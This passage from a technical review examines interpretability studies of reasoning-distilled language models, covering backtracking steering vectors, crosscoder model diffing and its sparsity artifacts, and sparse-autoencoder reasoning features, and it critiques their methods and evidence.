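Ward and colleagues took traces from the unsteered distilled model and marked every token where the activation pointed along the base-derived vector. The marked tokens covered much of the text rather than being concentrated just before backtracking. The model often continued normally where the direction was present, and it sometimes backtracked where the direction was absent.

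This is compatible with a real difference between the averages. Suppose, for illustration, that the direction is strong before 80% of backtracking sentences and 20% of all others. The averages would then differ clearly. But the distilled model backtracks in fewer than 2% of its sentences, so in every 1,000 sentences, a detector built on the direction would flag about 16 that backtrack and 196 that don't, and more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

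Ward and colleagues also noticed that the vector worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. They suggest that the distilled model combines several signals when it backtracks, and that they found one of them. A small increase in that signal wouldn't be enough, but a larger one could make up for the lack of the others.

They could not establish what the signal represents. According to their LessWrong summary, they looked into whether it might be something like uncertainty but found no clear result. Newer work makes this guess more plausible. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) had R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and two other reasoning models rate their confidence from 0 to 9 each time they proposed an answer in a trace. They then computed a confidence vector as the difference of means between high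 and low ratings. Adding this vector to the distilled model right after a proposed answer lowered the probability of a hesitation word by 0.34, and subtracting it raised the probability by 0.40.

The team computed a second vector directly from whether the model continued reasoning or stopped. Its effects were only slightly larger (0.38 and 0.43), and it barely changed the stated confidence, whereas the confidence vector changed both the stated confidence and whether the model continued. This pattern is consistent with low confidence being one cause of hesitation. But Cheng and colleagues did not study any base models or the 8B Llama, so nobody knows whether their confidence direction is the same as Ward's backtracking direction.

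### How well "wait" stands for backtracking

Ward and colleagues' results all concern hesitation words, so their conclusions about backtracking depend on how reliably those words indicate it. They checked this for the distilled model by comparing two ways of finding backtracking sentences, searching for the word "wait" and asking GPT-4o to identify them.

| Steering strength | "Wait" sentences that GPT-4o called backtracking | GPT-4o's backtracking sentences that contain "wait" |
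|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.4% | 64.9% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 8 | 48.1% | 68.0% |
| 12 | 47.7% | 62.9% |

Without steering, the two methods agree on roughly two thirds of cases. Under strong steering, GPT-4o no longer counts most of the "wait" sentences as backtracking. So the word count exaggerates the effect most where it looks largest, but it can't have created the effect. If the number of "wait" sentences rose tenfold between strength 0 and strength 12, the figures in the table would still imply nearly eight times as much backtracking, as judged by GPT-4o.

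The researchers also read sentences containing "wait" and judged about 83% of them to be real backtracking. In some cases where the methods disagreed, GPT-4o had labeled a backtracking sentence as uncertainty. By the researchers' judgment, the word count measures backtracking better than the table suggests, but their own result depended on that measure.

Much of the disagreement is about what should count as backtracking. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) lists "wait" as a keyword for reflection, in which the model checks what it has done, and lists "alternatively" and "another approach" as keywords for backtracking. By that classification, Ward and colleagues were mostly measuring self-verification.

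Cheng and colleagues' counts are consistent with this. In 88% of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, and in those traces it proposed that answer 4.7 times on average. When a proposed answer wasn't the last in its trace, a hesitation word followed it at least half the time. Many uses of "wait" in these traces must therefore introduce a recheck that ends with the same answer. These figures cover only what comes right after a proposed answer, and a "wait" in the middle of a calculation may more often lead to a new approach.

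Hesitation words can also be a sign that a model has met a problem, though they often appear without one. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, half of them with an inserted arithmetic error, and recorded whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. After RL, it did so for 74% of the solutions with an error and 25% of those without one.

*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) calls counts of backtracking phrases a surface measure. Its list of phrases was fixed in advance but not checked against hand labels, so the paper uses the counts only to compare conditions. That is a sensible rule, and comparing one distilled model with and without steering fits it. Comparing a distilled model with its base is riskier because the two already have different vocabularies.

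### The argument that training repurposed the direction

Step by step, Ward and colleagues' argument for repurposing is:

1. When Llama-3.1-8B reads a reasoning trace, its activations shortly before a backtracking sentence differ on average from its activations elsewhere. The difference defines a direction.
2. The distilled model has a similar direction.
3. Adding the base model's direction to the distilled model makes it backtrack. Neither a general disturbance nor a direct boost to the word "wait" explains this.
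4. Adding the direction to the base model does not make it backtrack.
5. So the direction existed before DeepSeek's training, and the training taught later parts of the network to respond to it by backtracking.

The paper states its conclusion with varying strength. At its most careful, it presents the results as an existence proof and attributes backtracking "at least in part" to the base model's representations. The abstract ends with a stronger claim, that models repurpose existing representations and do not learn new capabilities from scratch. The experiment supports only the careful version, because the single direction predicts backtracking poorly, so much of the behavior could still depend on new mechanisms.

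Even the careful version of the claim assumes that the distilled model relies on this direction without steering, which the five steps don't show. The results come from adding the direction, and testing reliance would require ablating it. The word "repurposed" also suggests that the direction had an earlier purpose, but so far nobody has said what Llama-3.1-8B used it for.

#### The base model was reading someone else's text

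In step 1, Llama-3.1-8B processes traces that its distilled version generated. Language models adapt their predictions to the style of the preceding text, so after a few hundred words containing several instances of "wait", a good model should assign a higher probability to another, and its activations may reflect this. The direction would then be real, but it might exist only while the base model processes this kind of text and play no role when it solves a problem in its own way.

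In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured how much the text in a model's context can, by itself, increase reflection. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected on its own work in 0.6% of its responses. When they had it continue traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, cut off just before a "wait", it reflected in 18.6% of cases. They take this as a sign that the model had a hidden ability to reflect before any reasoning training. Imitation of the surrounding text would produce the same result, however, and the experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct.

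Ward and colleagues still had good reason to use the distilled model's traces. A clean comparison required running both models on the same text, and the base model backtracks too rarely to generate enough examples. Human-written solutions that include self-corrections would be a useful alternative source of text. If the base model's activations on those solutions gave the same direction, it would be much harder to attribute the result to the style of R1's traces.

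Zhu and colleagues' result also suggests a fairer version of step 4. A base model starting from a bare prompt almost never writes "wait", so a steering vector has little to strengthen. When the base model continues from the middle of a distilled model's trace, it writes a reflection nearly a fifth of the time. If adding the direction at that point didn't raise this rate, that would be much stronger evidence that the base model doesn't respond to the direction.

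#### The outcome was a count of words

The objection to word counts matters most for step 4. Ward and colleagues checked their measure on text from the distilled model but also used it on the base model, and base models hardly use these words. Kou and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B used "wait" fewer than 0.01 times per 1,000 tokens in its answers, while its distilled version used it 3.25 times. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model that Ward and colleagues steered, used it 4.8 times.

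Counting "wait" and "hmm" can miss times when a base model reconsiders. In one base-model response that Zhu and colleagues print, the eighth step of a numbered list begins with "Reconsider". A model can also become much better at mathematics without starting to use "wait" often. In Kou and colleagues' tests, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which was trained with RL alone, solved 91.4% of MATH500, while its base model solved 10.8% with the same prompt format. The trained model wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens.

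Two different changes would therefore produce the result in step 4. DeepSeek's training may have connected the direction to changing course. Or it may have connected the direction to the word "wait", which then leads the model to reconsider because reconsidering followed that word in the training samples. Both are repurposing in a sense, but the second would mean that the model first learned a verbal habit and then learned a way of reasoning through it. Having experts label the base model's outputs without knowing which were steered would help to decide between these explanations, as would counting "alternatively", "reconsider" and similar words as well as "wait".

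#### Only one pair

These results come only from Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, and Ward and colleagues say they need testing on other families and sizes. The six pairs make that fairly easy, since repeating the experiment takes only a few hundred traces and the two models in a pair.

The closest thing to a repeat is the steering experiment by Zhu and colleagues, and its results look different. They computed a vector for self-reflection in each model, comparing the token just before "wait" with the same kind of token (a full stop, for example) in places where no reflection followed. This is a stricter comparison than subtracting the average of everything. For the base models, they used activations recorded while the model read a distilled model's trace. They then changed the activations by

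$$h' = h + \alpha\, v\, \langle h, v \rangle$$

The term $\langle h, v \rangle$ measures how much of the direction $v$ is already present, so a positive $\alpha$ amplifies that component. Ward and colleagues instead added the same vector at every step, regardless of the activation.

With this method, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 44.8% to 56.8% on MATH500, and its answers grew from about 1,300 to 2,700 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 44.0% to 57.7%. A direction for reflection can evidently affect a model without reasoning training. These results don't establish that the models backtracked more, because they cover only accuracy and length, and a longer answer may simply show more working.

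The models were also mismatched. DeepSeek built its small distilled Qwen models from the Math versions of Qwen2.5, but Zhu and colleagues used the general versions. Their Llama had already gone through chat training, which may have given it ways of responding to the direction that Llama-3.1-8B lacks. Neither study tested both kinds of steering on the same base model with the same measure of backtracking. This also makes it hard to judge the conflict with later experiments on the 8B Llama pair, from which some of the same researchers concluded that distillation adds new mechanisms.

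## Crosscoders: which features are shared and which appear only after distillation

Ward and colleagues searched for a single direction behind a single behaviour. A crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on both models of a pair, instead sorts tens of thousands of features by how strongly each one appears in the two models. Ideally, the features found only in the distilled model would be a list of what DeepSeek's training added. However, the usual way of training a crosscoder can make a feature that existed before distillation look new.

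### How a crosscoder sorts features

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at the AI company Anthropic. To compare a pair, researchers run both models on the same text and record their activations at the same layer, $h^B$ in the base model and $h^D$ in the distilled one. For each token, the crosscoder combines the two into one activity for each feature $k$:

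$$f_k = \text{ReLU}\left(e_k^B \cdot h^B + e_k^D \cdot h^D + c_k\right)$$

The $e$'s are learned vectors, $c_k$ is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds each model's activation from the same activities, but with a separate set of directions for each model:

$$\hat h^B = b^B + \sum_k f_k\, d_k^B \qquad\qquad \hat h^D = b^D + \sum_k f_k\, d_k^D$$

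So each feature has one activity and two directions, called decoder vectors. When the feature is active, it may add a long vector to one model's activation and a short one, or none, to the other's. Training minimises the loss

$$L = \|h^B - \hat h^B\|^2 + \|h^D - \hat h^D\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k\left(\|d_k^B\| + \|d_k^D\|\right)$$

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The last is an L1 penalty, which grows with each feature's activity and with the lengths of its two decoder vectors. It keeps most activities at zero.

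The penalty adds the lengths of a feature's two decoder vectors, which encourages features that belong to one model only. If a feature's decoder vector has length 1 in the distilled model and 0.3 in the base, dropping the shorter vector lowers the sum from 1.3 to 1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined into one, dropping the shorter vector would lower that length only from about 1.04 to 1.

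After training, the lengths show where each feature belongs. The relative decoder norm is the length in the distilled model divided by the length in the base, and a second formula turns it into a score between 0 and 1:

$$r_k = \frac{\|d_k^D\|}{\|d_k^B\|} \qquad\qquad s_k = \frac{r_k}{1 + r_k}$$

If a feature's length is 0.2 in the base model and 0.8 in the distilled model, the ratio is 4 and the normalised score is 4/5, or 0.8. Scores near 0 indicate base-only features, scores near 0.5 indicate shared features, and scores near 1 indicate distilled-only features.

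Lindsey and colleagues tried this with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features formed three clear groups. Nearly all were shared, and each model had four to five thousand of its own, most of which the team couldn't readily interpret. Most of the shared features pointed the same way in both models, but a few thousand did not. The team suspected that the fine-tuned model was using those old concepts in new ways.

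### Distilled-only features in three Qwen pairs

Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, applied the method to the 1.5B, 7B and 14B distilled Qwen models. Their crosscoders had 32,768 features and read the residual stream halfway through each network. The crosscoders were trained on 400 million tokens, half from general text and half from the finished R1's reasoning traces on mathematics, science and code.

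Most features scored close to 0.5, with fewer towards either end. Baek and Tegmark had GPT-4o-mini describe the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring features. The highest included features for self-reflection and verifying computations. In one example of self-reflection, the model finds the point it was looking for in a geometry problem, then writes "Wait". In an example of verification, it works through a test case for a program by hand.

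Some of the lowest-scoring features, which should belong to the base model, were also active in reasoning passages. Baek and Tegmark believe these features represent only the word "wait", because the base model seldom corrects itself and steering with them didn't make it do so more often. But a base model's failure to respond is weak evidence about what a direction represents. Ward and colleagues' base-derived vector didn't make the base model backtrack either, yet it did make the distilled model backtrack.

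Baek and Tegmark also leave it unclear which base models they used. They give the full names of the distilled models but call the others only "base model" or a short form such as "Qwen-1.5b". If they compared the distilled 1.5B and 7B models with the general versions of Qwen2.5 instead of the Math versions, some of the "distilled-only" features could come from Alibaba's mathematics training. A feature for checking calculations would be an obvious candidate. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), a later study of the 7B pair, specifies Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base model.

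#### Ablation and steering

To test whether the features affect the model's output, Baek and Tegmark chose words that mark four kinds of reasoning: "Wait" for self-reflection, "Therefore" and "Thus" for deduction, "Alternatively" for trying another approach, and "But" and "However" for contrast. They took the features that were active on these words and scored above 0.5, set the most frequently active ones to zero, and measured how the word's logit (the model's raw output for that word, before conversion to a probability) changed. The logit fell clearly for all four kinds in the distilled models but hardly changed in the base models.

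The drop in the distilled models is good evidence that these features help to produce the words. The contrast with the base models is less informative, because it partly results from selecting features that score above 0.5, which by definition have longer decoder vectors in the distilled model. If the feature with lengths of 0.2 and 0.8 has an activity of 5, ablating it removes a vector of length 1 from the base model's activation and one of length 4 from the distilled model's. A fairer test would remove vectors of equal length from both. The cut-off at 0.5 also includes many features that are nearly equal in the two models, so this isn't really a test of distilled-only features.

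Baek and Tegmark steered the distilled model by adding the decoder vector of a single feature while it was writing. One feature produced what they call over-thinking. Asked for 5 − 1, the unsteered model subtracts, checks the result by addition and answers 4. The steered model goes through coins, a number line, fingers and apples, repeatedly expresses doubt, and even concludes that the answer is 1 before returning to 4. Another feature shortened the reasoning. Asked for the next number after 16, 32 and 48, the unsteered model finds the constant difference and then goes on to consider multiplication, while the steered model adds 16 and stops. Baek and Tegmark suspect that this second feature is closely related to the ones active on "Therefore". They printed one example of each effect and gave no accuracy figures, so it's unknown whether shorter reasoning lowers accuracy on harder problems.

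#### Size and geometry

Baek and Tegmark also suggest that larger distilled models may have more features of their own, because the average score was noticeably higher for the 14B pair. But the average can also rise without any new features, because a model with larger activations overall tends to have longer decoder vectors, which raises every score. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) saw this kind of shift when they compared Google's small Gemma 2 model with its chat version in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*.

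The claim about geometry rests on word analogies. If a model represents "man is to woman as king is to queen" neatly, the four activations should form a parallelogram. Baek and Tegmark measured the departure from one as

$$\text{loss} = \frac{\|E_a - E_b - E_c + E_d\|}{\sqrt{\|E_a\|^2 + \|E_b\|^2 + \|E_c\|^2 + \|E_d\|^2}}$$

Suppose man is at (1, 0), woman at (1, 1) and king at (3, 0). With queen at (3, 1), the loss is zero. With queen at (3, 2), the top of the fraction is 1 and the bottom is 5, so the loss is 0.2. The real activations came from halfway through each network and were compressed to 20 dimensions.

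At 1.5B, word analogies generally formed better parallelograms in the base model than in the distilled one. At 14B, the distilled model did better on every type of word relation tested. The paper infers that larger distilled models have better-organised representations and that this improves their performance. But three sizes can't establish this trend, especially since the bases differ in more than size. It is also hard to see why tidier word analogies would help a model solve competition problems.

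### How a shared feature can look new

The main objection to using crosscoders this way is that the L1 penalty can make a feature look specific to the fine-tuned model when both models have it. Minder and colleagues show two ways this can happen.

The first, complete shrinkage, happens when a feature is present in both models but weaker in the base. Suppose that the feature's activity is 1, that it truly contributes a vector of length 1 to the distilled model's activation and 0.2 to the base's, and that λ is 0.5. For a true contribution $t$, training looks for the decoder length $\ell$ with the lowest value of

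$$(t - \ell)^2 + 0.5\,\ell$$

The best length is $t$ − 0.25, or zero if that is negative, so the distilled model gets a decoder vector of length 0.75 and the base gets none. Keeping the correct length of 0.2 for the base would add a penalty of 0.1, while leaving the feature out adds an error of only 0.04. The feature therefore gets a score of 1, as if it were entirely new, although the base has it at a fifth of the distilled model's strength.

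The second, latent decoupling, can happen even when a feature is equally strong in both models. ("Latent" is another word for a feature in the dictionary.) If a shared feature has an activity of 3 and a decoder vector of length 1 in each model, its penalty is 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, times λ. Two features with the same activity could replace it, one keeping only the base model's vector and the other only the distilled model's. The penalty would again be 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6, times λ, and the reconstruction would be identical, so the loss does not favour the correct description, which is a single shared feature.

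The split is more likely in real models, because the base and fine-tuned models may use the same concept in partly different contexts. An accurate dictionary would then need three features, one for the contexts the models share and one for each model's separate uses. The L1 crosscoder can represent the concept with only two, a "base-only" and a "fine-tuned-only" feature that point in the same direction. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in their Gemma crosscoder. In about 60% of them, the two features were mostly active in different contexts.

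This could well have happened in the Qwen pairs. If both models represent reconsidering, but the distilled model reconsiders far more often, an L1 crosscoder might well produce a separate feature for each model. That would also explain why some of Baek and Tegmark's lowest-scoring features were active in reasoning passages. Comparing the directions of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring features would test this, but Baek and Tegmark don't report doing so.

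#### Checking the labels and changing the loss

Minder and colleagues offer a check for existing crosscoders, called latent scaling. It takes a feature's decoder vector from the fine-tuned model and finds the multiple β that best fits the base model's real activations:

$$\beta_k^B = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \left\| \beta\, f_k(x)\, d_k^D - h^B(x) \right\|^2$$

The same calculation on the fine-tuned model's activations gives $\beta_k^D$. The ratio $\nu_k = \beta_k^B / \beta_k^D$ measures how strongly the feature is present in the base model relative to the fine-tuned model. In the shrinkage example, $\nu_k$ is correctly 0.2, even though the feature's decoder length in the base model is zero.

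Their fix is to train with BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty on vector lengths with a fixed average number of active features per token, for example 100. Shrinking a useful vector in the base model no longer reduces the training loss. The limit also discourages splitting a shared feature in two, because the two copies use up two of the allowed places instead of one.

The table shows how many features each kind of crosscoder assigned to the fine-tuned model alone, and how many of those were false, meaning ν was above 0.6. In the last row, the "before" model is R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and the "after" model is a version that NVIDIA trained further with RL.

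| Models compared | L1: fine-tuned-only | Of these, false | BatchTopK: fine-tuned-only | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B and its chat version | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and NVIDIA's model | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

Both models in the last row had already gone through DeepSeek's training, so that row doesn't test distillation. Distillation probably changed the models much more than a further round of RL did, so the share of false features may be lower in Baek and Tegmark's pairs than in that row. The chat comparisons are perhaps a better guide, and between half and two thirds were false in those.

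The cut-offs are partly a convention. Minder and colleagues use a slightly different score, and the feature with lengths of 0.2 and 0.8 would get 0.875 on it. They count a feature as shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6 and as fine-tuned-only if it scores 0.9 or higher, so this feature would belong to neither group.

They also tested whether the score identifies features that matter. They added selected features from the chat version of Gemma to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the predictions came to the chat model's. With BatchTopK, the higher-scoring half of the features closed 50% of the gap at the start of a response and the lower-scoring half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half closed no more of the gap than the lower-scoring half.

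Baek and Tegmark's study is highly vulnerable to these problems because they used the L1 penalty, ranked features by relative decoder norm, and had no check like latent scaling. The problems affect their claim that the features are unique to the distilled models. Their ablation and steering results in those models still hold, because they don't depend on whether the features also exist elsewhere. In the abstract on the workshop's page for *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, they wrote more cautiously that the distilled models have "significantly different" reasoning directions, but supporting that would require a comparison of angles, which the paper doesn't give.

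Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated things. They explain this by competition for places in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in two models, so a feature that helps only one has to cover more material to be learned. Baek and Tegmark ablated the most frequently active features, which may have been mixtures of this kind. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest a different fix from BatchTopK. They reserve a small set of features that must be shared and penalise those features less, which made the exclusive features easier to interpret in their tests.

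#### What a better crosscoder would still miss

Even with BatchTopK, Minder and colleagues can't tell whether fine-tuning created a feature or made an existing one active in new places. This distinction is at issue for the R1-Distill models. If DeepSeek's training made the distilled model use an existing backtracking direction at new moments, a crosscoder could correctly show a distilled-only feature for those moments, and Ward and colleagues could also be correct that the direction was repurposed.

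Crosscoders also miss part of the difference between two models. In the Gemma experiment, adding all the features closed 78% of the gap over the first few tokens of a response, but only 59% over whole responses, where the crosscoder's reconstruction error accounted for at least as much of the difference as its features did. This limitation matters more for reasoning models, because they do much of their checking and backtracking hundreds or thousands of tokens into a trace.

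Some real distilled-only features may have nothing to do with reasoning. About 40% of the chat-only features in Gemma were active mainly on the special tokens that mark the turns of a conversation. Most of the R1-Distill base models also had to learn a chat format, so a crosscoder trained on text with those tokens would probably find features for the format.

### Choosing features by their effect on "wait"

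Researchers can study a crosscoder's features without relying on their labels. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on layer 15 of R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base, and selected features by how much they affect the next word. According to the name of their published crosscoder, the comparison model was Llama-3.1-8B, which is the true base. Like Baek and Tegmark, they used 32,768 features and an L1 penalty.

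They cut the distilled model's traces off just before a "wait" and asked how much each feature contributed to the probability of that word. Let $M$ be the total probability of "wait" in its various spellings. The contribution of feature $k$ is the drop in $M$ when its activity is set to zero. Measuring that directly would take more than 32,000 runs for each trace, so they estimated it for all features at once with attribution patching:

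$$m_k = M - M_{f_k = 0} \;\approx\; f_k \left(d_k^D \cdot \nabla M\right)$$

Here $\nabla M$ is the derivative of $M$ with respect to the activation. If a feature has an activity of 5 and the dot product of its decoder vector with $\nabla M$ is 0.02, the feature adds about 0.1 to the probability of "wait".

After averaging over 620 traces, Troitskii and colleagues kept the 50 features that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most. The features that raised it were mostly active on "wait" and "But" in passages with backtracking or checking. Those that lowered it were more varied, including one active on full stops at the end of a line of reasoning and another active on final answers to mathematics problems. This makes sense because a model that is about to finish is unlikely to write "wait".

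#### What steering produced

The team then steered with each of the 100 features at ten strengths, always from the same point in one trace about finding three primes that add up to 100. Adding a raising feature often made the text collapse into "wait wait wait", and subtracting it made the word disappear. Troitskii and colleagues' best guess is that these features simply help produce the word. Ward and colleagues' vector from layer 10 didn't clearly do that, but their vectors from later layers did. The network may therefore have already turned part of the signal into a choice of word by layer 15.

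The lowering features had more interesting effects. One made the model go back to its initial approach, one made it recall unrelated facts, and one made it express uncertainty. Several others made the model wrap up when steered in one direction and keep reasoning when steered in the other. Some of these descriptions overstate the effects. The "uncertain" text mostly repeats "I don't know", and the recalled facts include "Goldlerian Numbers", which don't exist. The steering strengths were also very high. At 1.5, the added vector is one and a half times as long as the activation itself.

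Troitskii and colleagues tested how steering affects accuracy on 100 MATH500 problems for which the unsteered model had written "wait". The unsteered model had solved 81 of them. They steered with one feature at a time, at strength 1.5, but only for the first 100 tokens, because steering for longer damaged the text. GPT-5-nano rated how well the text matched the intended behaviour on a scale from 1 to 100.

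| Feature | Effect on "wait" | Problems solved | Median change in length | Match with intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81% | – | – |
| 188 | Lowers | 84% | +28% | 83 |
| 744 | Lowers | 81% | +39% | 58 |
| 25929 | Lowers | 79% | +21% | 31 |
| 31748 | Raises | 61% | +45% | 36 |

With 100 problems, a drop of twenty points is unlikely to be chance, though a difference of two or three easily could be. So one feature, active for the first 100 tokens, can do lasting harm to a solution. The test doesn't show that this feature normally guides good reasoning, because any vector of that size might do similar damage, and the team didn't report results for a random vector. All four features also made the responses longer, including the three that Troitskii and colleagues had picked for making "wait" less likely. Perhaps the model needed the extra text to recover from a bad start.

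The sparsity problem affects this study much less than Baek and Tegmark's. The selection, the steering and the MATH500 test all concern the distilled model alone. Only a chart of how many selected features are base-only, shared or distilled-only uses the relative decoder norm. Many features in both groups were shared. The lowering group had more distilled-only features than the raising group, and also some base-only ones. Troitskii and colleagues suggest that reasoning training leads the model to use many features to suppress "wait" as well as to promote it. They cite Minder and colleagues and tell readers to take the chart "with a grain of salt". This caution is justified because latent decoupling could produce this mixture of base-only and distilled-only features. They have published the crosscoder's weights, so anyone could run latent scaling on those 100 features to check the labels.

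## Reasoning features in a single distilled model, and the test with inserted cue words

Unlike a crosscoder, which needs both models of a pair, an ordinary sparse autoencoder can be trained on a single model. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained one on R1-Distill-Llama-8B to look for features that drive its reasoning. The autoencoder has 65,536 features and takes as input the output of layer 19, about 60% of the way through the network. They trained it on a billion tokens, half from ordinary chatbot conversations and half from R1's reasoning traces.

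### How the score picks features

The search started from words. Galichin and colleagues compared R1's traces with formal solutions to the same problems and looked for words that were much more frequent in the traces. They dropped those that are common in books, and chose ten of the rest by hand. They had in mind words like "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively", which they take to mark moments of reasoning. Their score, called ReasonScore, is high for a feature that is mostly active around these words:

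$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{\text{near}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{near}}}\,H_i^{0.7} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{\text{far}}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\text{far}}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{\text{near}}$ is the average activity of feature $i$ close to one of the ten words, from two tokens before it to three tokens after, and $\mu_i^{\text{far}}$ is its average activity everywhere else. Dividing by the sum over all features turns each average into a share. The factor $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words:

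$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{r} p_i(r)\log p_i(r)$$

where $p_i(r)$ is the share that falls around word $r$. It is 1 for a feature that is equally active around all ten and 0 for a feature that is active around only one, so a pure "wait" detector gets a poor score.

The team computed the score on 10 million tokens of traces and selected the top 0.3%, or 200 features. They read passages in which each was active and kept 46 that seemed to track uncertainty, exploration or reflection. The other 154 had activation patterns too ambiguous to classify.

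### What steering did to accuracy and length

Galichin and colleagues steered the distilled model with each of the 46 features in turn, adding its decoder vector at twice the feature's maximum activity. On MATH500, nine features raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to two points, and eight lowered it by up to four. They then tested those nine more thoroughly, along with one that shortened the traces. The table gives some of the results. Accuracy is for the majority answer among four responses, and trace length is the average in thousands of tokens. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions.

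| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

The team report 2.2% higher accuracy and 20.5% longer traces in their abstract, but these figures come from two different features. Feature 4395 gave the accuracy gain on MATH500 with traces only 5% longer, and feature 16778 gave the longer traces with an accuracy gain of 0.8 points. Feature 61104 had by far the largest gain on AIME but made traces slightly shorter on all three tests, so longer reasoning can't fully explain the gains.

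The gains are uncertain. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the jump from 53.3% to 66.7% is four more problems solved. The team chose the features for doing well on MATH500, so some of the gain on that test is probably luck. The team did not use AIME or GPQA to choose features, and six of the seven features in the published table improved on both, which is better evidence. But all seven are compared with the same unsteered baseline, and if that run scored a little low by chance, every feature would look better than it is. The published comparison also lacks a control in which a random feature is steered at the same strength.

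Other work on the same distilled model makes a real effect more likely. *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering with features from a different autoencoder raised scores on three mathematics tests by 1.7 to 4.8 points. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) did include random features as a control, and steering with the chosen feature improved accuracy relative to that control. The paper describes the feature as a conversational marker of surprise or realisation.

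### The test for the same features in the base model

The published version includes a test of the base model, which the abstract of the first version, *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025), did not mention. Galichin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B, the true base, using ordinary web text. They then continued its training in two steps, switching the text and the model one at a time, in either order. At each stage, they counted an original feature as present if the new dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

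| Model | Text | Of the top 200 | Of the 46 kept by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Web text | 6% | 0% |
| Distilled | Web text | 9% | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning traces | 17% | 4% |
| Distilled (text switched first) | Reasoning traces | 78% | 60% |
| Distilled (model switched first) | Reasoning traces | 73% | 51% |

They conclude that the features are "present only in models with reasoning capabilities". Khamadeev and Galichin (2025) made the same claim in *Reasoning-related features discovered in large language models*, on the website of AIRI, the institute where several of the team work.

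The second row is a problem for that conclusion. The distilled model certainly has these features, since the team found them there, yet the test detected none of the 46. The autoencoder was trained only on web text, where the features presumably play little role, so training would not have pushed it to learn them. A feature can therefore be missing from an autoencoder's dictionary and still be present in the model.

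The more informative comparison is between the base and distilled models on reasoning traces, 4% against 51% or 60%. This is good evidence that distillation changed something about these directions, but it doesn't show that the base lacks them. The autoencoders in the last two rows had gone through an extra round of training. The threshold is also strict for this purpose. Ward and colleagues' two backtracking vectors, with a similarity of 0.74, would barely have counted as the same, although they had nearly the same effect. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that the test can miss a feature that rotated during fine-tuning. A more direct test would be to run the base model on the same traces and measure how strongly its activations contain each of the 46 directions.

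### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

A feature that activates around "perhaps" and "alternatively" may respond to a kind of reasoning, or only to the words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) devised a test to distinguish the two. They ran it on six models: R1-Distill-Llama-8B (with Galichin and colleagues' autoencoder), Llama-3.1-8B, and four of Google's Gemma models.

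The researchers had a theoretical reason to suspect that the features were responding to cue words. Suppose a reasoning activation consists of a cue of length 3 in one fixed direction, plus a part of typical length 3 that varies from trace to trace over 100 other directions. With an L1 penalty of λ = 1, the best code shrinks every coordinate by 0.5 and sets any coordinate smaller than 0.5 to zero. The cue survives with length 2.5. The varying part averages about 0.3 per direction, so the code keeps only about 3% of that part's squared length. The model may be using both parts, but the autoencoder mostly records the cue. This idealised calculation assumes a perfect dictionary of perpendicular directions, so it only motivates the experiment.

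The experiment had three steps:

1. Ma and colleagues ran each model on 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary web texts, each up to 64 tokens long. They ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference between the average peak activity in the two sets divided by the standard deviation, and took the top 100.
2. For each feature, they found the words and short phrases on which it was most active in the reasoning texts.
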